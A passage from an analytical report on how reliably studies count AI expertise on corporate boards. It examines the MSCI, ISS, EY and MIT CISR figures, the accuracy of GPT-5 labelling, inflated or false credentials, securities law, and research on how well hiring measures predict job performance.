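| 2026 | EY | 5% |
| June 2026 | Morgan Stanley, ISS data | 17% |

The converted figure for 2025 is too low, again because directors with AI skills cluster on some boards. ISS-Corporate found that 24% of companies had one to three such directors and 6% had four or more. That works out to an average of at least 0.48 per company, or 4.4% of an eleven-seat board.

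Apart from the last row, these counts agree more closely than you would expect from the headlines. Companies attributed AI expertise to about 1% of directors in 2022 and to between 3% and 5% by 2025 or early 2026. But the sources all rely on the same company documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between independent sources would be.

### Why the ISS data give 17%

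Morgan Stanley left out executives, but this can't explain much of the gap. EY's 5% is about 275 people. Even if all of them were non-executives, they would make up less than 7% of non-executive directors.

Recruitment can't explain it either. Almost 700 non-executive directors have the AI label in the ISS data, and 62% of them, about 430 people, joined their boards in 2022 or earlier. EY's 1% for 2022 corresponds to only about 55 people. So either most of the 430 received the label while already in office, or ISS uses a definition that would have covered them all along.

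A wider definition seems the more likely explanation, because ISS also reports a higher share of directors with other skills. It credits 75% of non-executive directors with technology skills and 48% with information security skills. The Conference Board's figures are 51% for technology and 27% for cybersecurity. ISS's figures are therefore about 1.5 and 1.8 times as high for these skills, but more than 6 times as high for AI. "A related topic" could include data analytics, automation or much of software, and people probably agree less about what counts as AI experience than about security experience, which has established jobs and qualifications.

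One sector result also suggests that "AI skills" is a loose label. In the ISS data, 32% of real estate companies have three or more non-executive directors with AI skills, close to the 34% of information technology companies that do. Companies probably differ in how readily they credit directors with these skills, though real estate companies may instead have recruited unusually well.

The Conference Board's figures are also hard to reconcile. In October 2025 it reported that 44% of S&P 500 independent directors had technology expertise, but its December data put the share at 51% of directors. Both series start from 20% in 2021, and the cybersecurity figure was 27% both times. The seven-point gap is larger than the entire AI figure. If it came only from counting a different set of directors, the cybersecurity figure should probably have changed too. The Conference Board warned that companies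 report these skills themselves and that the disclosures often reflect priorities as much as verified abilities.

A study that defines AI expertise more broadly can still report a lower share of boards with an expert. ISS-Corporate counts a seat on an AI company's board as expertise, which MSCI doesn't, yet it found an expert on only 20% of S&P 500 boards in 2024. A year later, MSCI found one on about 25% of the US boards in its sample, even though it also required experts to meet conditions on independence and influence. Some of the difference could be growth in board expertise. The search methods also differed. ISS-Corporate looked for mentions of AI skills, while MSCI used GPT-5, which could infer expertise from a director's career even if the company never drew attention to it.

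MSCI's count of AI experts on boards rose almost fivefold in about a year, almost certainly because MSCI changed what it counted or how well it searched. In a 2023 podcast, it reported that half a percent of about 24,000 directors were AI experts, or 120 people. In a 2024 study using GPT-4, it reported 2.4% of 24,035, or nearly 580. For recruitment to explain the rise, companies would have had to appoint about 450 additional experts in that time. In 2022, when turnover peaked, newly elected directors made up 13.3% of the boards in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US companies. At that rate, about one new director in seven would have had to be an AI expert, compared with one in 200 among existing directors in the 2023 figures.

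### What 97% accuracy leaves open

Tufford and colleagues compared GPT-5 with analysts on 254 biographies and estimated its accuracy at 97%. Because experts are so rare, accuracy is a poor measure of whether a study has found the right people. GPT-5 labelled 286 of the 11,500 directors with a biography as experts, or 2.5%. If that is close to the true share, a program that labelled every director a non-expert would be right about 97.5% of the time while finding none of the experts.

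The number of experts in the sample matters more. At 2.5%, GPT-5 would have labelled about six of the 254 people as experts. An accuracy of 97% means that it disagreed with the analysts about seven or eight people. MSCI hasn't published how these disagreements divided between false positives (non-experts whom GPT-5 called experts) and false negatives (experts it missed). With eight disagreements, one possibility is:

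| | Analysts: expert | Analysts: not an expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: expert | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5: not an expert | 5 | 243 |

GPT-5 and the analysts agree on 246 of 254 people (97%). But the analysts identified only half of the people GPT-5 classified as experts as such, a positive predictive value of 50%. GPT-5 also missed five of the eight experts the analysts identified. Cohen's kappa would be about 0.41.

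Other divisions fit the published figures equally well. The last column below scales each case up to all 11,500 directors with a biography.

| Correct expert labels | False positives | False negatives | Positive predictive value | Experts among 11,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 8 | 100% | about 630 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 50% | about 360 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 0% | about 90 |

The bottom row is hard to believe, because GPT-5 had to justify its answers and at least some of its experts are obvious, such as the IBM director who edited an AI journal. The top row is quite possible, and would mean that MSCI's count is less than half the true figure. So the 97% doesn't show whether MSCI counts too many experts or too few. Publishing the four numbers would help only a little, because six labelled experts are too few to estimate a percentage. If three of the six were correct, the 95% confidence interval for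 the positive predictive value would run from about 12% to 88%.

MSCI could improve the validation by having its analysts read the biographies of all 286 labelled experts without seeing GPT-5's classifications. Other biographies would be mixed in so that the analysts couldn't guess the labels. This would give the positive predictive value directly, and reading 286 short texts would take only a few days.

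Finding the missed experts is harder. If analysts read 300 of the 11,214 biographies that GPT-5 rejected and found no expert, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 112 people, which is a lot compared with 286. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, they would have to read about 3,000. They could work more efficiently by reading every biography on which the three GPT-5 runs disagreed, plus a large sample of people with technical careers and a small sample of everybody else, and then weighting the results to match the whole group.

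With the same error rates, a method's labels are much more reliable where experts are common. Suppose a method recognises 90% of experts and wrongly labels 2% of everyone else as experts. Among 1,000 directors of ordinary companies, of whom 20 are experts, it finds 18 and adds about 20 false ones. Fewer than half of its labels are right, and its estimate of the share of experts is 3.8% when the true share is 2%. Among 1,000 senior staff at AI developers, of whom 500 are experts, it finds 450 and adds 10 false ones, so 98% of its labels are right. A method that fails on the S&P 500 might therefore do well at an AI company, provided its definition of an expert suits the people there. Good results at an AI company would not show that it works on ordinary boards.

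### Experts the counts miss

MSCI's count leaves out any experts among the 3,028 directors without a biography. If experts were as common among them as among the rest, there would be about 75 more, raising the total from 286 to 361. Comparisons between countries or years could be affected more. Companies in some countries may publish fuller profiles than those in others, which would make their boards seem to have more expertise. People who left a board early in the period may also be harder to trace than those still in office. If so, the count for 2022 is too low and the growth since then is overstated. MSCI doesn't break down the missing biographies by country or year, so it's unclear whether either problem is serious.

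Some of MSCI's national figures would be unreliable even with complete biographies, because they cover so few companies. Singapore had the largest share of boards with an expert who failed MSCI's further conditions, at 36%, but that was only five of 14 companies. Belgium came second with two of six.

In MIT CISR's 2020 study, 47% of chief technology officers passed the word-list test. The researchers took this as a sign of a real gap in skills, but the list may have missed many qualified people. Chief technology officers are among the few people in such a study whose jobs almost guarantee technical knowledge. If 90% of them understood how digital technology affects a business, the list identified only about half of those who did. Interviews with a few dozen of the officers who failed could have shown which explanation was better, but the study relied on biographies.

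The ISS data show a similar pattern. About 5% of S&P 500 non-executive directors have been chief technology officers, compared with 13% of those with the AI label. Since 17% of directors have the label, a little under half of the former chief technology officers have it, although rounding makes this a rough estimate. The rest may know little about AI, particularly if they left technical work long ago. Most directors with the label have never been chief technology officers, while 69% have been chief executives.

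Biographies also tend to miss what directors learn after they join. Morrison (2026), in *AI Governance*, summarises a Conference Board survey of 130 executives who work on governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship. Of these, 67% said their boards were building knowledge of AI through discussion at regular meetings, and 49% mentioned briefings by managers or experts. Neither would normally appear in a director's list of jobs and degrees. In the same survey, 23% rated their boards as highly fluent in AI, 51% as moderately fluent and 25% as having little or no fluency. These ratings have the advantage of covering the whole board and not depending on credentials. But many of the respondents probably aren't AI specialists, and some may hesitate to call their own board ignorant.

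MSCI's narrower count covers "integrated" experts, who must be independent of management. Of the 286 experts, 156 met all the conditions, and 14% of boards had at least one in mid-2025. The 19 companies with two or more include Coca-Cola, Procter & Gamble and Klépierre, a French owner of shopping centres, but not Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. Founders and managers can't qualify, however much they know about AI. This may also be why 41% of communication services companies, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, had an AI expert on the board but only 11% had an integrated one. Excluding insiders makes sense for an investor who wants independent oversight, but it makes the list a poor guide to how much board members know about AI.

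### From 24% to 72% on the same words

MIT CISR reran its 2019 word list in 2024 and found that the share of digitally savvy boards had risen from 24% to 72%. Woerner and her co-authors took this as a sign of "a strong pivot to digital issues by boards generally".

Counting only boards with at least three savvy directors makes the change look larger than it was. The share of boards that met this threshold tripled, from 24% to 72%, but the share of directors who are savvy may only have doubled. If every board has ten members and savvy directors are spread among boards at random, 24% of boards reach the threshold when about 17% of directors are savvy, and 72% reach it when about 34% are.

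Turnover could account for some of the doubling. In recent years, between 8.6% and 13.3% of directors in the Russell 3000 were newly elected. At 11% a year, about 44% of directors would be new after five years. If everyone who stayed kept the same label, about 56% of the newcomers would have to be savvy to bring the overall share to 34%. That is more than three times the rate among directors in 2019, which seems too high to result from recruitment alone. It is more believable that newcomers were twice as likely to qualify as their predecessors. In that case, about 46% of boards would have reached three savvy directors, and turnover would explain roughly half of the rise.

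Directors who stayed on their boards may also have learned about technology. Directors interviewed by MIT CISR in 2024 described growing concern with cybersecurity, more digital partnerships, and board presentations from a wider range of technical leaders and business heads. This explanation is plausible, but the study had only twelve interviews for that year, and what directors learned in meetings would appear in their biographies only if somebody added it.

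Changes in vocabulary could also have raised the count. A director who ran a retailer's website in 2012 might have had "responsibility for online sales" in an old biography and "led the company's digital transformation" in a new one, which is more likely to match even though the job is the same. A borderline director needs only one or two such edits to count as savvy, and a board that already has two savvy members then needs just one more to qualify.

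With its new list of words, MIT CISR classed 26% of boards as digitally and AI savvy, close to the original 24%. Boards may still have gained expertise between the two counts, because the new list uses words for newer technologies, which fewer biographies mention. A longer or shorter list would have given a different figure. As the new words become more common, the count will probably rise again, even if directors know no more than they do now.

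Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing the 2019 and 2024 biographies of directors who sat on the same board in both years. A new qualification or technical job would suggest that the director had learned something, while new wording for an old job would suggest that only the vocabulary had changed. Directors who joined between those years would show the effect of recruitment. MIT CISR hasn't reported such a comparison.

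In MSCI's study, Tufford and colleagues gave each director one label for the whole period, so the rise from 15% to 25% in the share of companies with an AI expert on the board must come from people joining and leaving boards. Companies may still describe a new director's past in more fashionable terms than they used for somebody who left in 2022. Even so, the rise of about 110 companies out of 1,120 in three and a half years is better evidence of real recruitment than the rise MIT CISR reported.

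## How do people and companies overstate expertise?

A biography can mislead without containing a false statement. A company may leave out of a director's biography a business that went bankrupt while the director sat on its board, or describe an old job in newer terms. Some people falsely claim degrees. Selective and generous descriptions are probably much more common than lies, because they take almost no effort and carry little legal risk.

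### When is a credential informative?

Employers can't observe ability before they hire someone, so they rely on what they can see. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) used the term "signal" for a characteristic that people can choose to acquire, such as a degree. He concluded that employers can use a signal to judge ability only if less able people need more time, effort or money to acquire it. If everyone needed the same amount, everyone would make the same choice, and employers couldn't tell them apart.

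In his example, less able workers are worth 1 to the employer and able workers are worth 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. That education costs a less able worker y*, and an able worker half as much. Less able workers go without it if 2 − y* is less than 1, and able workers get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. The table shows one value inside this range and one on either side:

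| Cost to less able workers | Cost to able workers | Less able: pay minus cost | Able: pay minus cost | Who gets the education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Everyone |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Able workers only |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 | No one |

In the middle row the employer can identify every able worker, even though education in this example doesn't make anybody more productive. But this depends on how much able workers are paid. If demand raised their pay to 3, less able workers would have 1.5 left after paying for the same education, more than the 1 they would earn without it, so they would have reason to get it too. A sudden rise in demand for AI experts can therefore make an existing credential less informative, even if the course stays the same.

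A doctorate in machine learning comes closest to the middle row. It takes years, and people who find research difficult need longer or give up. But that difficulty depends on research ability, so a doctorate is weaker evidence that someone can weigh an incomplete safety report. Spence pointed out that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others. A doctorate can also be especially expensive for very able people if they have to turn down a well-paid engineering job to study.

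A weekend certificate in AI belongs in the top row. Everyone pays about the same fee and spends about two days to get one, which is trivial compared with the value of a board seat. The certificate therefore mainly shows that its holder was interested in AI or wanted to seem interested.

A false claim in a biography is as easy to write as a true one. The only extra downside to lying is the risk of being caught, so such claims are informative only if people expect someone to check them.

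Spence's employer also learns how productive its recruits are, and stops paying for a signal that doesn't predict productivity. Boards and investors get much less feedback on AI safety decisions, since companies rarely reveal who made them, so a mistaken belief about which credentials matter could last a long time.

### Leaving out failures

Gow, Wahid and Yu (2018), in *Managing reputation*, compared the directorships people had held with those mentioned in the biographies that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Before 2010, the biographies left out 35% of directorships at firms that had filed for bankruptcy during the director's tenure, compared with 21% at firms that had not had a bankruptcy, an accounting restatement or a securities lawsuit. If 21% is the normal rate of omission, about three in five of the omitted directorships at bankrupt firms would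 have been left out anyway, perhaps to keep the text short.

The omissions seem to have helped the directors. Share prices reacted worse to an appointment when the company disclosed that the new director had sat on a troubled board. Directors whose biographies disclosed such a seat were also more likely to lose one of their current directorships within two years. But they were no less likely to win new directorships, which Gow and colleagues attribute to the extensive vetting of new directors. In a published response, *Discussion of "Managing reputation"*, Miller (2018) concluded that the omissions mislead both the labour market and the capital market. The result for new directorships suggests that boards that do their own checks are harder to mislead than investors who rely on the filing.

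Until 2010, the SEC required companies to list only the directorships a person held at the time. It then extended the requirement to every directorship held in the previous five years. The change reduced the share of past directorships that biographies left out from 59% to 32%, with a larger drop for troubled firms.

Gow and colleagues warn that researchers who infer people's backgrounds from biographies may need to allow for failures that the biographies leave out. This matters for counts of AI experts, because a job in AI usually improves a person's record even if the work went badly. A director whose AI project collapsed can truthfully claim to have "led AI development". That director may well have learned more than someone whose project went smoothly, but a reader of the biography can't ask about it.

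### New labels for old experience

*AI expertise on boards* (Patterson, 2024) reports that 25% of attendees polled at a US conference in 2024 said their boards had a dedicated AI expert, compared with 5% a year earlier. Patterson, who runs New Zealand's Institute of Directors, suspected "skills inflation", in which directors rebrand their existing digital skills or overestimate what they learned from a few courses.

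| Attendees' answer | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated AI expert on the board | 5% | 25% |
| Members with some knowledge of AI | 49% | 36% |
| No AI expertise | 46% | 39% |

The other two answers give some support to this suspicion. The share of boards with any knowledge of AI rose by 7 points, from 54% to 61%, while the share with an expert rose by 20 points. If the same boards had answered both times, at least 13 of those 20 points would have come from boards that already claimed some knowledge. Some of these boards may have recruited an expert, but it is easier to start describing a director with "some knowledge" as an "expert".

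Patterson also argued that AI experts would have had to fill nearly every new board seat to explain the rise, but this is an exaggeration. A board of ten replaces about one director a year, so roughly one new director in five would have had to be an expert. That is still about ten times the share that MSCI found among directors in general. However, different people may have attended in the two years, and Patterson doesn't give the number of respondents, so the poll is weak evidence of how much inflation there was.

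Company filings provide better evidence. EY's *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures* (Niemann, 2025) reports that 44% of the Fortune 100 companies it reviewed mentioned AI when describing directors' qualifications, up from 26% in 2024. Most of the companies that added AI experience to directors' biographies did so for existing directors.

The 44% also includes companies that only wanted a director with AI expertise. *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* (Morrison, 2025) breaks down the figure for the 80 companies that EY reviewed. At 35% of them, at least one director had AI expertise, and 15% listed it among the qualifications they wanted. These add up to 50%, which is 6 points more than 44%, so about 6% of companies were in both groups and 9% only wanted the expertise.

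When a company adds AI experience to an existing director's biography, the director could have learned something new, the company could have previously thought an old AI job not worth mentioning, or it could have relabelled ordinary management experience. EY's examples fit all three explanations. A certificate in AI ethics is new learning, somebody who developed AI software probably had relevant experience before anyone asked about it, and a chief executive with "AI growth initiatives" may only have approved a budget.

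### Inflated titles and false degrees

Companies can inflate a person's expertise through a job title without lying. For example, an insurer could give the title of chief AI officer to the manager who buys its software. GPT-5 could accept that title under MSCI's rule as "a senior role directly related to the subject", because a biography rarely describes the person's daily work.

Other titles are false. A man in Pune, India, claimed on LinkedIn to be chief executive of Anysphere, the US company that makes the coding assistant Cursor, but he had no connection with it. Deccan Chronicle's *Fake CEO Claim on LinkedIn Triggers Debate on Digital Misinformation* reports that the claim misled PitchBook, a financial database. A researcher who used PitchBook to check his LinkedIn profile would have found the same false title there.

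The best-known false claim to a technical degree is that of Scott Thompson, who became chief executive of Yahoo in January 2012. His biography, which Yahoo included in an SEC filing, said he had a degree in accounting and computer science from Stonehill College, but his degree was in accounting alone. Third Point, a hedge fund that wanted its own candidates on Yahoo's board, exposed the discrepancy in May, pointing out that the college had not awarded computer science degrees until four years after he graduated. Thompson left Yahoo ten days later.

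Thompson had been chief technology officer of PayPal, so he probably knew a good deal about technology anyway. A false credential is good evidence that someone is dishonest, but not that they lack the expertise.

In a more recent case, Anthony Capone, the chief executive of DocGo, claimed to have a graduate degree in artificial intelligence and later admitted he had made it up. *Caught in a lie, CEO of embattled firm caring for NYC migrants* (Calvan, 2023) reports that he resigned on the day the Albany *Times Union* published the story. Under MSCI's 2026 rule, the invented degree alone could have qualified him as an AI expert.

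In cases like these, people often look into a degree because they are already worried about something else. DocGo was under scrutiny over a $432 million contract with New York City that it had won without competition. At the University of St. Thomas in Houston, professors checked the résumé of their business dean, Mario Enzler, because they were unhappy with his leadership. According to Inside Higher Ed's *Dean Resigns Amid Claims He Lied About Academic Credentials* (2022), they found that his bachelor's degree was actually from a high school, and that the Italian university he named for his doctorate didn't grant such degrees.

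The AI startup Hayden AI has accused its former chief executive of lying on his résumé, according to Mean CEO's *AI startup sues ex-CEO, saying he took 41GB of email*. This is one side's allegation, made in a lawsuit in which the company also accuses him of taking company email and selling shares without approval.

Such cases can't show how common false claims are, because people who behave well in other respects may never be checked. A 1984 study by the psychologists Cathy Anderson, Jack Warner and Cassie Spencer tested how readily job applicants exaggerate by asking which tasks they had experience of and including some that didn't exist. Nearly half claimed experience of at least one nonexistent task. Some may have assumed that an unfamiliar phrase described something they had done under another name. Directors may also be more careful than ordinary applicants, since their biographies are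 public, so the result is weak evidence of how common false claims are on boards.

### Rewritten biographies in MSCI's count

Companies had a reason to rewrite biographies after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. This is why Tufford and colleagues applied each director's latest biography to their whole study period. (Their report misdates the launch to November 2023, but the date plays no part in the calculation.)

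The method removes some false growth by applying the later, inflated descriptions to earlier years. Suppose that a group of 1,000 directors always contains 10 AI experts and 20 people with borderline backgrounds, such as managing a data business. Companies describe the borderline directors as technology executives in 2021 and as AI leaders in 2025, and the researchers accept the later description. Over the period, 40% of each type leave before anyone rewrites their biographies, and similar people replace them.

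| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Real experts | 10 | 10 |
| Count using the biographies of each year | 10 | 30 |
| Count using each person's latest biography | 22 | 30 |

Using the latest biographies, the 2021 count is 22, made up of the 10 experts and the 12 borderline directors who stayed. That is more than twice the true number, which coding the 2021 texts would have given. The count then rises by 36%, to 30, even though the amount of expertise hasn't changed, because the eight borderline directors who left keep their old descriptions while their replacements get new ones. MSCI's own figure rose by about two-thirds, from 15% to 25% of boards, so inflation on this scale would account for only part of that rise.

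Tufford and colleagues also combined the biographies of anyone who served on several boards, so one company's generous description of a director can make that person count as an expert on all of those boards.

A second count could have used each director's last biography from before ChatGPT's release. This would have avoided most of the new vocabulary, but it would have missed anything directors learned later and left out many newcomers. If the two counts were close for directors who served throughout, rewriting biographies could not have mattered much.

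### Writing for the measure

Once investors start to count AI experts, companies have an incentive to write biographies that raise the count. In late 2025, EY spoke to institutional investors that together manage $55 trillion. Some said that "technology" in a skills matrix may no longer be specific enough. Investors were also exploring using AI to assess directors' quality, although none used it to make voting decisions. EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI* advises companies to list specific technology skills in their matrices and biographies, and to make their disclosures machine-readable.

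This sensible advice could make biographies more informative. "Built fraud-detection models at a bank from 2014 to 2018" is more useful than "technology experience" and easier to check. But it also helps companies whose directors have little relevant experience, because they now know that software will scan biographies for AI skills.

MSCI's published prompt gives companies even more precise guidance. A company secretary could paste a director's draft biography and the prompt into GPT-5, read the model's reasons for rejecting the director, and revise the text until it passed, adding an executive certificate if nothing else worked. The final biography could be entirely true, and the process might take an afternoon and cost as much as a short course.

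The incentive will grow if investors act on the results. In April 2026, MSCI presented its findings to a group of large investors, who said a best-practice standard or checklist for meetings with companies would be among the most useful things it could give them. A company that knew the checklist in advance could prepare for it in the same way.

Researchers would do better to publish the rule for identifying expertise, and apply it to biographies that companies wrote before they knew about it, than to keep the rule secret. Secrecy would make it harder for companies to tailor biographies to the rule, but it would also stop outsiders from finding its faults. Nobody could have criticised MSCI's treatment of certificates if the prompt had stayed private. Researchers could also ask for details that are hard to produce without the experience, such as what a person built, when, and with whom. Keyword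 counts can mislead even when nobody is gaming them, as the rise from 24% to 72% in MIT CISR's repeated count suggests.

### Checks and their limits

A degree is the easiest claim to verify. A university can usually confirm whether someone graduated, when, and in which subject, although it may need the person's consent. That check would have exposed Thompson's missing computer science degree before Yahoo hired him. With Enzler, the checker also had to know what kind of institution each degree came from. He had spent four years at another US university before St. Thomas appointed him, and apparently neither university had noticed a problem with his résumé. Confirming a real degree doesn't show how much the holder remembers, or whether a 1990s AI course is of much relevance to language models.

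Dated copies of old biographies can show when a claim first appeared. Proxy statements are especially useful because the SEC keeps them in a public database, where a company can't quietly change them. Websites are less reliable. St. Thomas deleted Enzler's profile and the announcement of his appointment. The Internet Archive had copies of both, but neither mentioned his academic credentials. An archive can show that a company added "AI" to a director's biography in 2023, but not whether the old version left something out or the new one exaggerates.

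Publications and public code let other specialists judge the quality of a person's work. A paper on how to test language models, for example, is better evidence of relevant expertise than a line about "AI leadership". But senior researchers sometimes put their names on papers they contributed little to, and most engineers at AI companies write code that outsiders can't see. A lack of public work is therefore weak evidence that someone who has spent their career in industry or government lacks expertise.

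AI tools have made these records harder to interpret. In October 2026 Santiago Schnell, a mathematical biologist, resigned as provost of Dartmouth College after a faculty committee investigated his use of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026) reports that the committee found he had used it to "meaningfully alter his writing" and had not been forthcoming about this. He had used Anthropic's Claude to revise text, troubleshoot code and work on figures for one research paper without making the disclosure the journal required, according to International Business Times UK's *Ivy League Official Who Warned Against AI Cheating Resigns*. The committee found no breach in a second paper. Schnell has said that he used AI as an editorial aid and that it did not replace his own ideas, and his lawyer disputes the fairness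 of the review.

The case shows how hard it is to tell from a finished paper who did which part of the work, though it doesn't suggest that Schnell lacked expertise in his field. The committee relied on records from his university Claude account and laptop, which someone compiling a dataset of experts could never obtain. In Spence's terms, AI tools make the signal, a respectable paper or program, easier to produce, probably most for people who would have struggled to produce one alone. Work from before late 2022 avoids most of this problem, but it is less likely to concern the systems that decision-makers now have to judge.

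### Does securities law keep biographies honest?

Listed companies have reasons to be careful about claiming expertise, because US rules prohibit materially false or misleading statements in proxy statements, and a lie can lead to lawsuits, penalties and dismissal. In terms of Spence's model, the law adds a expected penalty for people who falsely claim expertise and none for people who have it. Suppose that passing as an expert is worth 1 to someone who isn't one, and that getting caught would lose them 5. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 0.5, so lying is still worthwhile. At 30%, the expected loss is 1.5, which is more than the gain.

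The fall in omissions after the SEC's 2010 rule suggests that companies respond to legal requirements. Niemann notes that the SEC also took action in its 2024 financial year against companies for "AI-washing", or exaggerating their use of AI. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has since said that it will narrow its enforcement to fraud and manipulation. It might still act on an invented degree under that approach, but probably not on a generous label for someone's expertise.

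In the best-known prosecution, the Justice Department charged the former chief executive of Nate, an online shopping startup, with fraud in April 2025 for saying that the company's product ran on AI when people were doing the work by hand (Morris, 2025, *A tech CEO has been charged with fraud*). The SEC brought a parallel case. In a legal commentary on the allegations, Nisli writes that the executive raised more than $42 million between 2019 and 2022, and that engineers secretly processed orders by hand during demonstrations for investors. A news report exposed the claims in June 2022, almost three years before the charges.

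A case about a director's expertise is much harder to make. Investigators can establish whether software or a person processed an order, but "AI experience" has no agreed meaning. A company can defend using the phrase for a director with a short certificate by pointing to the certificate. It would also be hard to show that investors lost money because of one vague line in a biography. The law therefore discourages invented degrees much more than relabelling. Relabelling is probably more common, and if so, it would distort the counts most.

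Proxy rules also apply to only some of the people who make AI safety decisions. Private companies don't have to publish a biography of each director for shareholders, though they are still subject to fraud law when they raise money, as the Nate case shows. Securities law doesn't cover government officials' biographies.

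## Do credentials and experience predict good judgement?

Even an honest biography helps outsiders assess a decision-maker only if people with stronger records tend to judge better. Companies rarely reveal who made a safety decision, so the closest evidence comes from psychological research on hiring and from studies comparing experts' reputations with the accuracy of their answers.

### Validity coefficients

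Psychologists usually express criterion validity as a validity coefficient, which is the correlation between something an employer knows about candidates, such as a test score, and how well they do the job. A coefficient of 0 means the score is no help in predicting performance, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly.

Suppose an employer has two candidates and hires the one with the higher score. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the chance that this candidate is the better performer is

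1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the validity coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.1 the chance is 53%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. With 0.4 it is 63%, so the employer still picks the wrong person more than a third of the time. The odds improve if the candidates are far apart. When their scores differ by two standard deviations, the chances are 56% and 73%.

A predictor with a small coefficient is more useful to an employer who hires thousands of people than to a board choosing one head of safety. The slight advantage it gives adds up over thousands of hires, but luck will usually outweigh it in a single choice.

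### Evidence from hiring

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) re-examined decades of research on how well different selection methods predict job performance, usually as rated by supervisors. The table compares its estimates with those from Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 review, which dominated the field until then. The last column applies the formula above to the newer estimates, except for education, where it uses the older estimate because the 2021 paper did not update it.

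| What the employer uses | 1998 estimate | New estimate | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored using performance data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 62% |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored by judgement | – | 0.22 | 57% |
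| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of education | 0.10 | – | 53% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

The biographical questionnaires are the nearest equivalent to coding published biographies. Employers ask applicants about their past, then decide which answers should count, using either performance data or their own judgement. MSCI and MIT CISR mostly used their own judgement to decide what counts as expertise, so the fairer comparison is 0.22, the figure for that method. Even 0.22 is probably too high for biographies, because companies choose what to put in them, whereas applicants all answer the same questions. To use the better method, based on performance data, researchers would need to know how good several hundred people's past decisions were.

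The figure for years of experience comes from *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019), which combined 81 samples of workers. Experience gained before joining an employer correlated at 0.06 with job performance, 0.11 with performance in training and 0.00 with whether people left their employer. Counting only experience in relevant tasks, jobs or occupations raised the correlation with job performance to just 0.07.

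In an interview published by BusinessDay, Van Iddekinge suggested that these measures predict performance poorly because they record whether somebody held a job, not how well they did it. The same is true of most biographies. He also said that experience predicted performance better three months into a new job than after two or five years, and that measures of specific tasks, such as hours spent flying, predicted it better than years as a pilot. For an AI executive, the equivalent of flying hours might be the number of evaluation reports they have reviewed in detail, which biographies never mention.

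Van Iddekinge and his co-authors note in a post for LSE that earlier studies had found a moderate relationship between time in the current job and performance. A director who has spent five years on the same company's safety committee may therefore have an advantage over a newcomer who has held more jobs.

These figures are averages, and results vary between settings. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett and colleagues put the middle 80% of validities for structured interviews between 0.18 and 0.66. The same calculation for years of experience gives a range from −0.07 to about 0.21, so more experienced people did slightly worse in some settings.

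### The dispute over range restriction

Many of the 1998 estimates are higher because of how researchers corrected for range restriction. An employer can observe job performance only among the people it hired. If it hired the applicants with the highest test scores, their scores will vary less than those of all applicants, which weakens the correlation between scores and performance. For example, if an AI company hires only outstanding programmers, programming skill may explain little of the difference between its best and worst engineers, even though most people couldn't program well enough to do the job.

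Researchers can correct for this if they know how widely scores varied among applicants and among employees. For example, if a company hires the top half of applicants on a test, the standard deviation of scores falls to 60% of its original value, and the correction raises a modest coefficient by about two-thirds. But most studies don't report the spread among applicants, so earlier meta-analyses used figures from the few that did.

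Sackett and colleagues objected to borrowing these figures, which came from studies of applicants. In about 80% of studies, researchers had instead tested existing employees, whom the company had usually hired by some other method. Hiring would have narrowed the spread of these employees' scores by less than 10%, unless that method was closely related to the test or the company was extremely selective. Sackett and colleagues therefore did not correct for this narrowing where they lacked sound information.

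In *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) replied that Sackett and colleagues had assumed this without checking the scores. They pointed to a large set of US government studies of ability tests, whose manual reports the spread of scores in each group of workers. John Hunter had found that this spread was about a third smaller than in the working population. In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) added that a lack of information about range restriction doesn't show that there was none.

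Sackett and his co-authors answered in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* that a later reanalysis of the government studies implies a reduction of only about 14%, after allowing for applicants being more alike than the whole workforce. They accept that leaving out the correction can produce a small underestimate. Fine (2025) offers some support for their position. He gave the same assessment to employees and unrestricted applicants at two large financial institutions and found no significant difference in validity, but this was one assessment in one industry.

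The dispute matters most for tests of cognitive ability, where the estimate is 0.51 or 0.31 depending on whose corrections you accept. It makes little difference to the estimate for experience. If years of experience varied 1.5 times as much among applicants as among employees, about the ratio Hunter used to correct for ability tests, the coefficient would rise from 0.07 to roughly 0.10. For the coefficient to reach 0.20, experience would have to vary almost three times as much among applicants as among employees.

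### Reputation and accuracy

Job performance includes being punctual, cooperative and easy to manage, so it is only a rough measure of judgement. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) measured judgement more directly, in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people who worked in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. Participants introduced themselves, predicted how well they and the others would do, and then estimated quantities that the researchers could check. They discussed their estimates and answered again.

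The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. Their self-ratings correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94, even in workshops where most people hadn't met and knew each other only from short introductions. Those introductions covered training and experience, much like a published biography. More experienced people got higher ratings in every workshop.

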